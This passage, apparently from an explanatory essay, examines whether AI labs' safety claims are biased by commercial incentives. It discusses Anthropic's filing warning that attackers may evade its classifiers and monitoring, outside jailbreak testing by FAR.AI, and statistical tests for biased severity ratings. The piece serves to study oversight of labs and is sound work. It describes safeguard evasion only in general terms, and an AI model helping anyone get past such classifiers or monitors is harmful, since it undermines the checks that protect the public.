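Investors and business customers create similar pressures. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the company's warning that a serious incident at any AI lab could provoke a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt Anthropic's business. Each lab therefore has an interest in its competitors' safeguards as well as its own, but may be tempted to rely on theirs instead of paying for its own. Business customers can ask for proof of good safeguards before they buy,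 and FAR.AI suggests that governments make its minimum standard a condition of public contracts. But a company that buys an AI model for security work also wants one that rarely refuses.

A lab can benefit simply from appearing strict. The State of AI, a news site, argues that warnings about extreme risks have set Anthropic apart from its competitors and helped it recruit staff. A lab that wants such a reputation has a reason to build strong safeguards, but also to exaggerate how dangerous its models are and how hard they are to jailbreak.

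The same article points out that a company is legally liable for what it tells investors. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic warns in its filing that attackers may get around its classifiers and monitoring, and that these safeguards may become outdated or be "inadvertently disabled", as happened with the contractor chats. The warning is blunter than most launch announcements, but companies also have a reason to overstate risks in such filings, because a long list of warnings helps protect them from lawsuits.

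### How to tell an incentive from a bias

An incentive means only that a lab would gain from errors in its favour. To show that its assessments are biased, critics would need evidence that errors favour the lab more often than chance or honest disagreement can explain.

Outsiders can already check some of the labs' claims by attacking released models. FAR.AI, for example, failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which supports Anthropic's claim about the model. FAR.AI also tests models for labs before release, so it has interests of its own, but it has still published very poor results for Google and xAI. Such checks can't show what a lab knew before release, how well its monitoring works or which results it left out.

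The Gujarat study suggests looking for results that cluster just within a limit. If a lab had to keep harmful answers below 5% and its models repeatedly scored 4.8% or 4.9%, while independent repeats of the tests gave 7%, that would be strong evidence of bias. Most labs publish no numerical limit, so outsiders have nothing to compare the results with.

The timing of rule changes is another possible sign. One revision shortly before a difficult release could be a coincidence, but a series of revisions that each lowered a requirement the next model would have failed would be much harder to explain that way. To check this, outsiders would need dated test results from before each revision, but Anthropic's public log records only the changes and the company's reasons for them.

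Severity ratings would allow a more direct test. Suppose a lab and an independent panel separately rate the same jailbreaks and disagree about 20 of them. If neither side tends to rate jailbreaks lower than the other, the lab should give the lower rating in about ten of these cases. The chance that it would do so in 16 or more is about 0.6%. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose appeals to independent experts, which would produce some of this data, especially since they also want labs to publish how often their leaders overrule the experts.

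Even a consistent difference could have an innocent explanation, since the lab may know that its monitors caught the researcher within minutes, or that the jailbreak fails on a newer version of the model. Both sides would therefore need the same information before they gave their ratings. Before it knew the result, the lab would also have to commit to publishing the comparison.
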